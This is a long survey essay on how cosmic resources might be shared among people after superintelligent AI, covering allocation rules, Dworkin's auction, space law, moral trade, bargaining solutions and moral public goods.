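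*The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (Ramsahoye, 2026) turns Hanson's terms into two scales. Cultural integrity is how well a community keeps its way of life as new members arrive and children grow up. Permeability is how easily people and ideas cross its borders. When both are high, distinct cultures last and people move freely between them. Ramsahoye places Nozick's framework in this category. Strong cultures behind closed borders trap their members. Weak cultures with open borders are replaced by a single culture that spreads everywhere, and weak cultures behind closed borders stagnate. Ramsahoye warns that defences against takeover can also keep people from leaving.

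The designs themselves range from fairly open to almost sealed:

| Design | Who holds a share | What the framework authority may do | What residents can count on | What it should solve | Borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal archipelago | Associations, which may overlap | Very little | Freedom to leave an association | Freedom amid cultural diversity | Open to people leaving |
| Patchwork | A corporation for each territory | Nothing, as there is none | Only what the owners find profitable | Bad government | Open to people leaving; owners choose who enters |
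| Archipelago | Communities with charters | Stop wars and spillovers, protect leavers and children, tax | A free way out and a place in the capital | Endless disputes over indirect harm | Open to people leaving, closed to unwanted media |
| Individual simulated universes | Each person | Run base reality and allocate resources | A world fitted to their values | Merging incompatible values | Closed unless users choose to visit or share |
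| Private utopias | Each person alive when the AI starts work | Build the utopias and forbid unauthorised copies of people | A utopia of their own | Securing a minimum for everyone | As open as the holder wants |

Permeability covers the movement of both people and ideas. In Archipelago, anyone may leave a community, but the community may keep out almost any idea. UniGov's class for children is therefore essential. Without it, a community could respect the right to leave and still lose hardly anyone, because people who grew up there wouldn't know they had anywhere else to go.

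Individual simulated universes have no equivalent of that class. Yampolskiy thinks it would probably be better for users to forget they are in a simulation, so that they don't start to feel that nothing outside their own minds is real. But someone who doesn't know about other universes can't ask to visit one. The AI would have to remind people from time to time that they are in a simulation and ask whether they wanted to stay.

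## How shares are set

Anyone who divides resources needs a rule for how much each holder gets. People who expect a particular rule may start preparing for it years ahead, so the choice of rule can change how they behave before anyone divides anything. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger judges possible rules partly by this effect. He considers four ways to share resources once superintelligent AI exists:

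- in proportion to what people control now, including AI systems
- equally among everyone now alive
- with no fixed shares, by letting an AI with good values use everything wherever it does most good
- in proportion to the good that people did beforehand

Hubinger favours some mixture of rewarding past good and using resources where they do the most good, though he expects a superintelligence with good values would find something better than any of the four options.

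### Present wealth and power

If nobody chose otherwise, shares would follow present wealth, because the profits from AI and space settlement would go to whoever owned the companies. *If the stars were given out today* calculates these shares using the bank UBS's estimates of personal wealth and assuming 2 × 10²¹ reachable stars. People would get about 4.4 million stars for each dollar they own. Those with less than $10,000 would get about 3% of a Milky Way each, while millionaires would average about 79 Milky Ways. The 26 people who each have more than $50 billion would together get more than the poorest 39.5% of the population. If humanity settled only the Milky Way, people would get one star for about every $4,500 they own, and the poorest group would get roughly one star for every six people.

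*Dos Capital* lists what would need to be true for today's investors to end up owning galaxies. Humans would have to remain the main owners of capital and make sensible decisions among minds far more capable than their own. Governments would have to avoid large-scale redistribution, and everyone would have to respect private property indefinitely, however much one person owned.

In *On Owning Galaxies*, Simon Lermen doubts that property rights would survive the arrival of superintelligent AI. People keep their property only while they or a state can defend it, and such an AI would be stronger than any state. Even a benevolent AI would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it arrived. Scott Alexander replies that an AI might keep following its company's rules, which would probably require it to serve users and obey the law. Politicians and rich shareholders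 would then want to keep money valuable, and nobody would have much time to replace it.

If people expect wealth or power to determine their shares, they have a reason to seek control of AI systems instead of making them safe. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* raises this objection to AI 2040, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which people receive claims on space and the rich buy many of them. People who expect to permanently keep whatever they hold when advanced AI arrives may take reckless risks and fight any safety measure that delays their gains. The essay adds that the inequality would affect how long people live as well as how comfortably, since someone with 1,000 galaxies could keep a mind running about 1,000 times as long as someone with one.

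Sharing by power makes more sense as a deal between rivals who don't yet know who will win. Suppose Ana, who needs only a modest home, has a 20% chance of winning all 1,000 star systems, and her rivals offer her a guaranteed 200. The guarantee gives her 99.5% of what she could want, while the gamble gives her about 20% on average. Ben, who values every system equally, would be indifferent between the two. Two countries racing to build superintelligence could make a similar deal, but it would have to be binding before either won, because the winner would have no reason to share.

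### Rewarding past contributions

Hubinger thinks that rewarding people for the good they have done gives the best incentives before the division. But someone who once helped humanity might still use a galaxy badly after the division.

A commenter replied that the incentives could be bad too. Suppose Vera can try to save the world herself, with a 10% chance of success and a 90% chance that everyone dies. If she leaves the job to someone better qualified, the chance of success rises to 15%, but the other person gets the credit. If Vera mainly wants galaxies, she will do it herself, and the threat of a penalty won't deter her because nobody will be left to impose it if she fails.

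The commenter suggested judging people by what they could reasonably have expected to achieve, or capping the reward so that a person who saves the world gets about as much as anyone else who was unusually helpful. Another commenter proposed reducing people's shares according to the proportion of possible histories in which they destroyed the world. But Vera's uncertainty may be about a fixed fact, such as whether a training method is safe. If it is safe, she destroys the world in almost none of the histories in which she uses it, so her share would barely be reduced even though she gambled and was lucky.

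The philosopher John Rawls's difference principle would also limit Vera's reward. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* explains, Rawls allows inequality only as far as it benefits the worst-off, so by his standard the reward should be no larger than it takes to get her help. G. A. Cohen goes further and objects to paying talented people extra merely because they would otherwise hold back, though he would still compensate them for unpleasant or dangerous work.

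### Using everything where it does most good

If an AI uses all resources wherever they do the most good, people gain nothing by grabbing them first. Hubinger thinks that people also gain nothing by behaving well, and that those alive today might not agree to the plan.

One commenter thought a strong incentive had been overlooked. If the AI gave existing people no special weight, it might recycle them into beings that produce more happiness from the same matter, and anyone who expected that would try to stop the plan. Another commenter, who favours equal shares among the living, saw no reason why non-utilitarians should give up resources for utilitarianism when utilitarians can pursue it with their own share.

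The plan also depends on deciding what is good. People who still disagree about that after reflection would face the same disagreement again, unless they trusted the AI to settle it.

### First possession

These rules all assume that some group or authority has the right to hand out the stars. John Locke, in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), began instead with individuals taking things that nobody owned. He argued that a person who works unowned land comes to own it, at least where there is "enough, and as good" left for others. Philosophers call this condition Locke's proviso. Nozick asked whether an astronaut who clears a spot on Mars comes to own the spot, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe.

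The proviso is hard to satisfy when supplies are finite. Suppose ten settlers each take one of ten galaxies, leaving none for an eleventh. The tenth claim then breaks the proviso. But this means the ninth settler left only a galaxy that nobody could rightfully take, so the ninth claim breaks it too, and the same argument invalidates every claim back to the first. Nozick therefore read the proviso more weakly, as requiring only that an owner not make others worse off than if the thing had stayed unowned. Since nobody uses distant galaxies now, a settler could usually meet this condition while taking a great many of them.

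In a free-for-all, whoever launched first could claim almost everything. Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013) calculates that about six hours of the Sun's energy would be enough to begin settling the whole reachable universe. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) warns that a free-for-all would reward people for burning resources to make their probes slightly faster than everyone else's, although nobody knows how much they would waste.

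Hillel Steiner, in *An Essay on Rights* (1994), argues that each person has a right to an equal share of the value of natural resources. Anyone who takes more must pay for the excess into a global fund that everyone draws on equally, so people can't get rich at others' expense by arriving first. People own what they make, so a settler would owe something for the untouched galaxy but nothing for the cities built there.

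### Dworkin's auction

Steiner's rule requires a way to compare the value of different resources. Giving everyone identical bundles would avoid the comparison but would leave most people worse off than they could be. For example, someone who prefers apples and someone who prefers oranges would both want to swap some of their fruit.

Ronald Dworkin proposed an auction in 1981. He imagined shipwreck survivors on an empty island who each get the same number of clamshells to bid with. An auctioneer adjusts the prices until everything sells. The result should pass Dworkin's "envy test", meaning that nobody would prefer another person's bundle to their own.

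Suppose pilgrims, farmers and programmers each have 100 tokens. They can bid for a sacred hill, 160 fields and 100 units of computing power. The pilgrims want the hill above everything else and would like some fields too. The farmers want fields, but would also accept the hill as pasture, which they value as much as 40 fields. The programmers want only computing power.

The auctioneer prices each field and each unit of computing power at one token, and the hill at 20. Both the pilgrims and the farmers want the hill at that price, so the auctioneer raises it. At 40 tokens the farmers no longer gain by buying it and drop out. The groups end up with these bundles:

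| Group | Buys | Tokens spent |
|---|---|---|
| Pilgrims | The hill and 60 fields | 40 + 60 |
| Farmers | 100 fields | 100 |
| Programmers | 100 units of computing power | 100 |

No group prefers another group's share to its own. The farmers think the pilgrims' share is worth 100 fields, the same as their own. The pilgrims have the hill, which they wouldn't give up, and the programmers have all the computing power. If the groups had split everything into thirds, the farmers would have had only 53 fields and the programmers 33 units of computing power.

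An auction works well when groups want different things, but it can't settle a dispute over a single irreplaceable thing. Suppose the farmers also hold the hill sacred, and both they and the pilgrims want it more than everything else combined. At 100 tokens the hill has two buyers, and at 101 it has none because neither group can afford it. Whichever group goes without the hill will envy the other, and no number of fields would make up for the loss. The groups could take turns if their beliefs allow it.

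An equal split leaves Ben much less satisfied than Ana, but on Dworkin's view he gets no extra tokens for having ambitions that cost more, because he has the same purchasing power as everyone else. Dworkin would compensate people for bad luck, though. He imagines them buying insurance before they know what talents or disabilities they will have, and would use the premiums to pay those who turn out to be unlucky.

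### An equal split of the galaxies

Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach. That is 2.5 galaxies for each of about eight billion people. But this count assumes travel at the speed of light, and the volume that spacecraft can reach is proportional to the cube of their speed. At half the speed of light, each person's share would be about a third of a galaxy. At a tenth of the speed of light, 400 people would share one galaxy.

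Giving each person the same number of galaxies wouldn't give them equal amounts of anything useful, since one might get two dwarf galaxies and another two giants. *The Evolution of Galaxy Number Density at z < 8* (2016) shows that the number of galaxies also depends heavily on how small a galaxy can be and still count.

Distance also affects how much people value a galaxy. Even at the speed of light, travellers would need 30 billion years to reach half of the galaxies and 100 billion years to reach 99% of them. Some people would hardly mind the wait, while others would trade a distant galaxy for a house on Earth. An auction in which everyone starts with equal tokens would let people bid for what they prefer.

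### A slice of the Sun

A smaller proposal, from the 2026 online post *Splitting the Sun Equally*, covers only the solar system. It would give each person one nine-billionth of the Sun's energy output, which by Ord's figures is about 3,700 times the power all of humanity now uses.

People could collect sunlight up to their own entitlement for free, and anyone who collected more would have to rent other people's slices. Each person would set a price for their slice in a central database, and a state would match large users with the cheapest slices available. For example, the owner of a solar farm might receive a bill for $283, due within 30 days, and the state would pass the payment on to the owner of the slice. Like Steiner's fund, the scheme charges people who take more than an equal share and pays those who take less. It also gives everyone a reason to want solar power to grow.

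According to the post, the scheme probably wouldn't help much this century. Almost all sunlight now goes to waste, so charging for it might slow down something useful. The payments would also probably be tiny at first, because as long as some slices are unrented, their owners will undercut one another until the price is close to zero. People could live on the rent only once solar collectors were using nearly all of the Sun's output. And if owners could choose their tenants, an energy company might refuse to hire anyone who wouldn't rent it their slice cheaply.

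If owners could sell their shares of space outright, ownership might soon become unequal again. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue* compares tradable claims on space to the vouchers that ordinary Russians received when the state sold off its companies. Many sold their shares cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy. The essay proposes banning sales of space resources, even though a ban would also prevent trades that benefit both sides. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* describes another option, in which a state fund owns the assets and pays people the dividends. People could not sell their shares, but they would depend on the state that ran the fund.

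### Shares for groups

The auction gave each group 100 tokens, regardless of its size. If there were ten pilgrims and 1,000 farmers, each pilgrim would have 100 times as much to spend as each farmer. A small culture may need this protection to survive, because if tokens were allotted per person, the farmers could outbid the pilgrims for the hill.

Giving every group an equal share rewards groups for splitting. Suppose three groups get 100 tokens each, and one of them, a village of farmers, registers as two villages. The farmers would then hold 200 of 400 tokens instead of 100 of 300, though their number hasn't changed. Someone would therefore have to decide which groups qualify for a share. If shares depend on group size instead, shrinking groups have a reason to oppose a new count, as suggested by the history of Lebanon, which has held no official census since 1932.

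### Copying and breeding

If every person gets an equal share, a group can gain resources by adding members. Hubinger worries that this would encourage people to spread their ideals and to create others who share them. The commenter who favours equal shares replies that superintelligence may arrive too soon for this to matter, and that people could agree not to compete in this way. That reply is reasonable if resources are divided once and soon, but it doesn't help if newcomers keep receiving shares.

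Suppose two communities of a million people divide a fixed stock of resources by population and recalculate their shares every year. One grows by 2% a year and the other stays the same size. After a century, the growing community has about 7.2 million people, and its share has risen from 50% to 88%. The resources per person in the other community have fallen to less than a quarter of the original amount.

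Digital people could multiply far faster. *Splitting the Sun Equally* gives the example of one who buys a lot of computing power, runs a million copies of themselves, and puts all but one into storage. If each copy gets a share, this person's holdings grow about a million times, while everyone else's shrink by only about 0.01%, which they might hardly notice. But if the number of copies doubled every day, they would hold nearly half the Sun's output after 33 days.

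Copying a person is worthwhile whenever the copy's share is worth more than the resources needed to create the copy and keep it running. If everyone does this, the population grows until a share is barely worth the resources that one more copy requires. People might then be no richer than they were before the division, however much there was to divide.

To stop people from gaining resources by copying themselves, a reply in the discussion of *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue* suggests counting all the copies of a person as one claimant. But a copy that has lived separately for 50 years looks a lot like a different person, and someone could get round the rule by making copies with small changes. The framework authority could instead require anyone who creates a person to give the new person a share of their own resources. That would remove the reward for copying and protect everyone else's share.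 However, a child with many siblings would start life with less, through no fault of their own.

### Cut-off dates

The authority could also give shares only to people alive on a certain date, so that making copies after that date would not bring in more shares. A future date would encourage people to have children or make copies before the deadline. A past date would avoid this, as long as nobody expected the authority to change it.

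A cut-off would be harsh on people born just after it. About 130 million babies are born each year, so a date one year too early would deprive each of them of 2.5 galaxies. Because deaths would partly offset births, including those babies would reduce everyone else's share by less than 1%. Later generations would depend on gifts and inheritance. If a couple's descendants doubled in number every 30 years and divided the couple's holdings equally, each would have about a thousandth of an original share after 300 years.

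Delaying the division would lose very little by comparison. According to Ord, about three galaxies pass out of reach each year, so waiting 1,000 years would lose about 3,000 of the 20 billion now within reach. Even a million-year delay would lose only about 0.02%.

The authority dividing the resources could release them in stages. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue* reports that the scenario's supplement on space considers distributing 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. The essay instead suggests allocating everything within 1,000 light years first and leaving each shell beyond that for a later decision. That first region covers only a small part of the Milky Way, so people could correct a bad first round later. But groups that received resources in the first round would have the best bases for reaching the next shell and might use them to control later decisions.

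### Future people, animals, digital minds and the dead

Releasing resources in stages would help future people only if they could claim what the living had saved for them. One of Hubinger's commenters argued that people who didn't know whether they would be born early or late would never agree to give everything to the early ones. The commenter who favours equal shares among the living saw no reason to imagine being in that position, because later people might have altered themselves too much for the two groups' situations to be comparable. This commenter added that if there were a good argument for sharing with later people, a superintelligent AI acting for a living person would find it and share voluntarily. Future people would then depend on the living, or their AI, being persuaded.

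Animals can't bid in an auction or run a zone, so trustees would have to act for them. An equal share for each animal would leave humans with almost nothing, since farmed chickens alone outnumber people about three to one, and there are far more insects. Weighting animals by how much they can feel or want would avoid this, but people disagree about the weights. Trustees would also have to rely on their own idea of what is good for an animal, because it is unclear what a chicken's idealized values could be. Protection from cruelty in every zone might matter more for many animals than owning a galaxy.

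Besides copying, digital minds raise the problem of speed. One might run 1,000 times faster than a human brain and so live through 1,000 years in each calendar year. If it also used energy 1,000 times as fast, an equal stock would run out 1,000 times sooner by the calendar, although the mind would have experienced as much by then as if it had run slowly. Giving every mind enough energy for the same number of calendar years would avoid this but reward minds for speeding up. Denying digital minds any share would remove these incentives, but it would be unjust if some are people in every way that matters.

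Several of the rules would let the dead influence how resources are divided, even though they can't use them. Dividing by present wealth does this through inheritance, which Steiner would not allow. He argues that the dead have no rights, so their property should go back to everyone. If shares rewarded past contributions, many of the people who had earned the most would already be dead. Giving their shares to their heirs could still encourage living people who care about their families to contribute, but some of the largest shares would go to people who had done nothing to earn them.

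### What space law allows

None of these rules has legal force in space. Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars countries from appropriating outer space or any celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. Article VI makes governments responsible for what their companies do there.

Countries still disagree about whether a company may own what it mines on the Moon. The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed laws that allow it. The Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles, also hold that mining is not in itself a national claim to territory. But the Outer Space Treaty requires countries to use space for the benefit of all, and The Space Review notes that there is no universal agreement on how to apply the treaty's principles to mining. A United Nations working group has until 2027 to study the subject and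 consider whether countries need a further agreement.

The Federation of American Scientists' *One Small Step* (2023) points out that existing arrangements provide no internationally recognised development rights and no means of enforcing them. If two companies claimed the same crater, they would have no agreed court to go to. Dennis O'Brien proposes giving companies property rights in return for accepting public obligations. Ternier, in *Governing the Commons Beyond Earth*, would treat space resources as a commons and prefers rules like those for deep-sea mining to mining rights for states.

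At the scale of stars, a right to keep what one extracts would amount to first come, first served, though it sounds modest for a tonne of lunar ice. A company that surrounded a star with solar collectors could take almost everything of value from it without claiming to own the star. *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* warns that a country or company could become more powerful than the rest of the world combined by taking resources within the solar system. It recommends starting now to build international agreement that the treaty forbids such grabs.

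## Bargaining and trade after the division

Whatever rule sets the shares, many holders will own things that someone else wants more than they do. Even after an equal split of every resource, some holders can gain by trading unless all of them would exchange one resource for another at the same rate, and groups with different ideals seldom would.

### Moral trade

Holders can also trade promises about how they will behave. A moral trade is an exchange that makes the world better by each party's moral views. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) gives the example of two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants fewer animals to suffer. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty, but he eats meat and doesn't think animals matter morally. He agrees to give up meat if she gives 1% of her income to the poor, so each makes a small sacrifice and gets more of what they care about most.

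Even direct opponents can trade. In another of Ord's examples, a supporter and an opponent of gun control each plan to give $1,000 to opposing campaigns whose effects would roughly cancel out. Both would rather see the $2,000 go to Oxfam, which they both like. Sometimes no simple agreement is better for both sides, as when two groups could achieve more by working together but each slightly prefers its own project to helping with the other's. They can then toss a coin to choose the project, or the group whose project is chosen can give something to the other's cause.

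Ord says the main obstacle is trust. Victoria can't easily check what Paul eats, and it is even harder for her to know whether he would have become a vegetarian anyway, in which case she is paying for nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill think superintelligent AI could make contracts that nobody can break, which would help with the first problem. The second might remain, because a contract can't show what someone would have done without it.

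### Stratified utopia

The online essay *Stratified Utopia* (2025) applies the idea of trade to the whole cosmic endowment. It contrasts "mundane" values, such as raising children and enjoying the weekend, with "exotic" ones, such as maximising total wellbeing. Mundane values can be satisfied with modest resources, but they concern particular people and places in the fairly near future. Exotic values can always be better satisfied with more resources, and it matters little whether a galaxy is close or takes billions of years to reach. A trade could therefore allocate nearby resources to mundane values and distant ones to exotic values.

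The result would be a series of shells around the Earth. The innermost would be today's world without atrocities such as factory farming and extreme poverty. Farther out, people would live for centuries, redesign their bodies or move into simulations. The outermost shells would hold whatever arrangement of matter best serves people's idealized values, and perhaps nobody would live there. The proposal favors dividing by place over dividing by time, because a division by time would mean that people on Earth were eventually told the ordinary era was over.

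A small example in the essay shows what each side gains. Let *x* be the share of near resources that goes to unusual values, and *y* the share of far resources that does. The two sides' utilities, meaning how well each does by its own standards, are:

- ordinary values: 100(1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*)
- unusual values: *x* + 100*y*

Each side cares 100 times as much about one kind of resource as about the other.

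| Division | Ordinary values | Unusual values |
|---|---|---|
| Half of each resource to each side | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Near to ordinary, far to unusual | 100 | 100 |
| Far to ordinary, near to unusual | 1 | 1 |
| Everything to ordinary | 101 | 0 |

If both sides start from the equal split and trade, each nearly doubles the value it gets. The ordinary side comes within one point of the value it would get from owning the whole universe.

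### The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions

Many other deals would also beat the equal split, so the two sides need a way to choose among them. Bargaining theorists start from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails (here, 50.5).

The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties should choose the deal with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point. If *u* and *v* are the two sides' utilities, they maximise

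(*u* − 50.5)(*v* − 50.5).

The two utilities sum to 101 + 99(*y* − *x*), which is at most 200. The gains therefore sum to at most 99, so their product is largest when each is 49.5. Only the full trade, with *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, achieves this.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different solution from a different set of axioms. Each side's maximum gain is the most it could get while leaving the other no worse off than at the disagreement point. The solution gives both sides the same fraction of their maximum gains, and makes that fraction as large as possible. In the example, the ordinary side could at best take all the near resources and 49.5% of the far ones, for a gain of 49.995. The unusual side's maximum gain is the same. The full trade gives each side a gain of 49.5, or 99% of its maximum, and no other deal gives both sides as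 much, so the full trade is the outcome under this solution too.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions don't always agree. Suppose two colonies are dividing 100 units of power, every unit is equally useful, and neither colony gets any if they fail to agree. Both solutions give each colony 50. Now suppose the second colony's equipment can't use more than 50 units. Nash's solution is still 50 each, since that deal remains available. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first colony about 67 and the second about 33, because the most the second could gain has halved. People with modest wants might reasonably prefer Nash's rule, at least in this case.

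Neither solution requires anyone to compare one side's happiness with the other's. If the unusual side measured its utility in units a tenth the size, its numbers would be ten times as large, but the chosen deal would be the same. This helps when the parties have incompatible ideas of what is worth measuring. Real bargainers don't reliably follow either rule. In experiments, many people look for an easy division that benefits both sides.

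### How likely is it?

The author of *Stratified Utopia* puts the chance of such an outcome at about 5%, based on four premises:

- **Resources go to whoever values them most (75%).** Markets and negotiation could both bring this about. So could a single ruler or AI that gave weight to both kinds of values.
- **Ordinary and unusual values have comparable influence when the division happens (50%).** This fails if one group wins outright, or if an AI with alien goals wants every star for itself.
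- **The two kinds of values still want different resources by then (45%).** Devotion to Jerusalem or the Ganges can't shift to another galaxy. But a person who told an AI to make as much money as possible would be sending it after the same galaxies as everyone else.
- **The arrangement lasts (30%).** It might if defending a galaxy is much easier than conquering one, or if an AI can enforce agreements indefinitely.

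Multiplying the four numbers gives 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.3 ≈ 0.05. The author calls this a naive multiplication and expects to revise the numbers easily. In a reply to a critic, the author accepts having started from an attractive future and then looked for ways it might come about. The critic thought a war over values would more likely end with one winner taking everything than with a tidy set of shells.

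The third premise matters most for a partition based on idealized values. If people who now care mainly about their families would, on reflection, want to fill galaxies with happy lives, then giving them only the Earth would satisfy their current values but not their idealized ones. The author recognises this problem. One reply is that people devoted to their families might refuse any reflection that weakened this devotion, so their idealized values, by their own standards, would still centre on their families.

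Some conflicts over nearby things would also remain. The author concedes that sacred sites can be contested, as in Jerusalem, where some people would grieve if the Third Temple were never built and others would grieve if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were demolished to make room for it. Offering either side distant galaxies, however many, is unlikely to settle that dispute. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, notes that offering people money to give up something sacred tends to make them less willing to compromise. They are more open to a deal in which the other side also gives up something sacred.

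### When both sides want the same stars

Linear preferences don't rule out trade by themselves, since both utilities in the example are linear. Tomasik imagines one group that needs planets for their metal and another that needs stars for their energy, and they can trade profitably however much each wants. Trade becomes difficult when both sides have linear preferences over the same resources. Suppose Ben, who wants as many happy lives as possible, shares 1,000 star systems equally with someone who wants as many great works of art as possible. If every system suits both purposes equally well, neither has anything useful to offer the other.

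Two groups could still gain by finding one use of their resources that serves both aims. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such a use a hybrid good. They call two views resource-compatible if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both, even when the best use on one view is nearly worthless on the other. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might jointly create a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise.

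If Ben and the art lover devote all 1,000 systems to a hybrid use that each considers a fraction *h* as good as their own favourite, each gets the equivalent of 1,000*h* systems instead of 500. They gain only if *h* is more than a half, and even a perfect hybrid would only double what they have. Moorhouse and MacAskill think good hybrids are unlikely between linear views, because each view's best use of a star is probably very specific.

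Similar views can be especially hard to reconcile. Two people who want the universe devoted to worshipping different gods may find no activity that counts as worshipping both. Either might strike a better bargain with someone whose values are less similar, such as an environmentalist.

Such conflicts may become more common as people get richer. Forethought's researchers expect people with linear preferences to end up with most of the resources, partly because people with limited wants will trade away what they don't need. In a stratified utopia, the galaxies given up by people with ordinary values would then go to many groups with rival linear preferences, who would have to divide them again.

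A few parties might refuse even a fair split. Tomasik considers someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half of all matter would give this person a quarter of the greatest possible value, while an even chance of getting all the matter would give them half of that value on average. They would rather gamble than share, though Tomasik thinks such people are rare.

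### Moral public goods

Two holders can at most double their value with a hybrid, but larger groups can gain much more. If *n* people with equal shares all switch to a use that each considers a fraction *h* as good as their own favourite, each gets *n* × *h* times as much value as before. With enough people, even a use that everyone values far less than their favourite can be worth funding.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a case in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everybody values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of the shared good a thousandth as much as a galaxy of the private one. If each decides alone, they all choose the private good. If they all switch, each gets a million galaxies worth a thousandth as much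 to them, which makes everyone 1,000 times better off by their own standards.

A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit from it themselves. One example today is poverty relief in distant countries. The economist Milton Friedman observed in 1962 that people might willingly give to the poor if everyone else did, but not otherwise.

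The more strongly people prefer their private goods, the more of them have to take part. In another of Forethought's examples, ten billion people have $10,000 each and value the private good five billion times as much as the shared one. Acting separately, they each spend $400 on basic needs and $9,600 on the private good. If they all agree to match one another, each dollar a person gives brings $10 billion to the shared good, so they each spend $100 on basic needs and $9,900 on the shared good. A single ruler with the same preferences and all the money would have nobody to match with and would spend nothing on the shared good. Forethought concludes that spreading power widely could do a lot of good if people can coordinate.

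### Free riding

Coordination is difficult because each owner does better by letting the others contribute. Suppose a million owners have one galaxy each, and each values a galaxy of the shared good at 1 point and a galaxy of their private good at 1,000. If all of them pool, each gets a million points. An owner who withdraws while the others keep pooling loses 1 point and gains 1,000, but if everyone withdraws, each ends up with only 1,000. The others can't punish an owner who withdraws by denying them the shared good, because the owner benefits as long as it exists.

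One remedy is an assurance contract, in which people promise to pay only if enough others sign. If the contract requires everyone's signature, one stubborn or confused person can block it. If it requires 90%, each person hopes to be among the 10% who don't pay. Forethought modelled the second kind of contract. With 1,000 people who value a dollar spent on the shared good 1% as much as a dollar spent on the private one, it succeeds about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value it 0.001% as much, the chance of success is only 0.001%, even though success would give each signer $900 worth of benefit for every dollar paid.

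Advanced technology could make this worse. Someone who expects to be offered such a contract could alter their own mind so that they no longer cared about the shared good. The organisers would then see no point in asking them to contribute, and others would fund the good anyway. Organisers could respond by demanding contributions from everyone who had ever cared about it, but people might hurry to change their values before the organisers committed to that rule.

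Forethought also describes how people's reasoning could discourage free riding. If the universe contains enormous numbers of minds that think alike, one person's choice is evidence of what the others will choose. Someone who holds back should then expect the others to hold back too, which makes free riding unattractive. This only helps if people accept that way of making decisions and think their choices are closely enough linked.

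Governments have usually solved the problem by taxing people, and Forethought thinks this is still the best approach. It is therefore wary of futures where individuals fully control their own resources, or where millions of independent states cannot make one another contribute. This counts against Patchwork and the liberal archipelago, which have no common body strong enough to levy a tax. Alexander's UniGov could levy one, but it would then be using people's shares for purposes some of them reject, which the partition was supposed to prevent.

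Zones could fund some shared goods by taxing their own residents. In one of Forethought's examples, a nationalist values the good of the nation 100 times as much as something all humanity values. This person gains more by pooling resources with a billion compatriots than with all ten billion people on Earth. But some shared goods would need more contributors than a small zone has. If people valued a private good five million times as much as a shared one, pooling would not be worthwhile within a zone of one million people, but it could be across ten such zones. Forethought considers ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible.

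### When pooling doesn't help

People also need some goals in common, because if their idealized values differ completely, they have no shared good to fund. If their values fully converge, they will fund shared goods without a deal. A popular goal might still be bad. For example, Forethought mentions that people might pool resources to punish wrongdoers excessively.

The thousandfold gain also depends on linear preferences. Many people today seem to give a fixed fraction of their income to good causes and rarely give more when they learn that a charity achieves much more per dollar than they had thought. A matching scheme makes the shared good cheaper for people like that but doesn't change how much they spend on it.

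With other preferences, the shared good does better if one person owns everything. Suppose there are 1,000 units of resources, and everyone wants one unit for themselves before they spend anything on the shared good. A single owner would keep one unit and spend 999 on the shared good. A hundred owners would keep 100 between them and spend 900, even if they coordinated perfectly. If returns diminish more gradually, Forethought finds that many coordinated owners usually fund the shared good better than one owner does. Many uncoordinated owners do worst, because each has too little to satisfy their private wants. Dividing resources widely without coordination could therefore be worse for shared goals than not dividing them at all.

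### What happens if there is no deal

Bargains also depend on what each side can expect without a deal, which is called the disagreement point. When rivals are competing to control everything, Tomasik bases this point on each side's chance of winning. In one example, one side wants to preserve wild ecosystems and the other wants to end the suffering of wild animals. Winning is worth 100 to either side and losing is worth 0. If the preservers have an 80% chance of winning, the disagreement point is 80 for them and 20 for their rivals. With the range of compromises that Tomasik assumes, Nash's solution gives the preservers about 89 and the animal advocates about 33, so both gain but the stronger side still gets much more.

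The outcome can therefore depend heavily on whether people bargain before or after they receive secure shares. Suppose Ana, who wants a good home for her community, and Ben each have an even chance of winning all 1,000 star systems. Under Nash's solution, they would agree that Ana gets about 31 systems and Ben gets 969, leaving each with about 97% of what they could want. If Ana's chance of winning were only 20%, she would get about 15 systems and still be 94% satisfied.

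Suppose instead that an authority has already given each of them 500 systems, which leaves Ana almost fully satisfied and Ben only half satisfied. Ana hardly needs most of her systems, but she has no reason to give them up unless Ben can offer something else she wants, such as a system closer to home. Secure equal shares protect people like Ana from having to bargain from a weak position, but they can also leave large amounts of resources with people who have little use for them.

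The disagreement point gives each side a reason to look stronger or more stubborn than it is. It also gives each side a reason to make a failure to agree worse for the other, and bargaining then starts to involve threats.

Tomasik thinks the easiest time to divide space is before the first probes leave. Once people have spread out, communication becomes slow. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies, is about 110 million light years wide. If representatives from across it met at its centre, they would take up to 55 million years to arrive by radio signal, and their decisions would take up to another 55 million years to get back. Inspectors could travel the same way to check that the inhabitants of distant galaxies were keeping their promises, but the inhabitants might destroy the inspectors, and it's unclear who could stop that.

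A group that expects to gain influence may do better by waiting. Tomasik thinks concern for wild animals could grow a lot, so its supporters shouldn't settle too early for too little. But waiting can also leave a party worse off. The discount company Groupon turned down a $5.75 billion offer from Google in 2010, and by 2012 it was worth less than that on the stock market.

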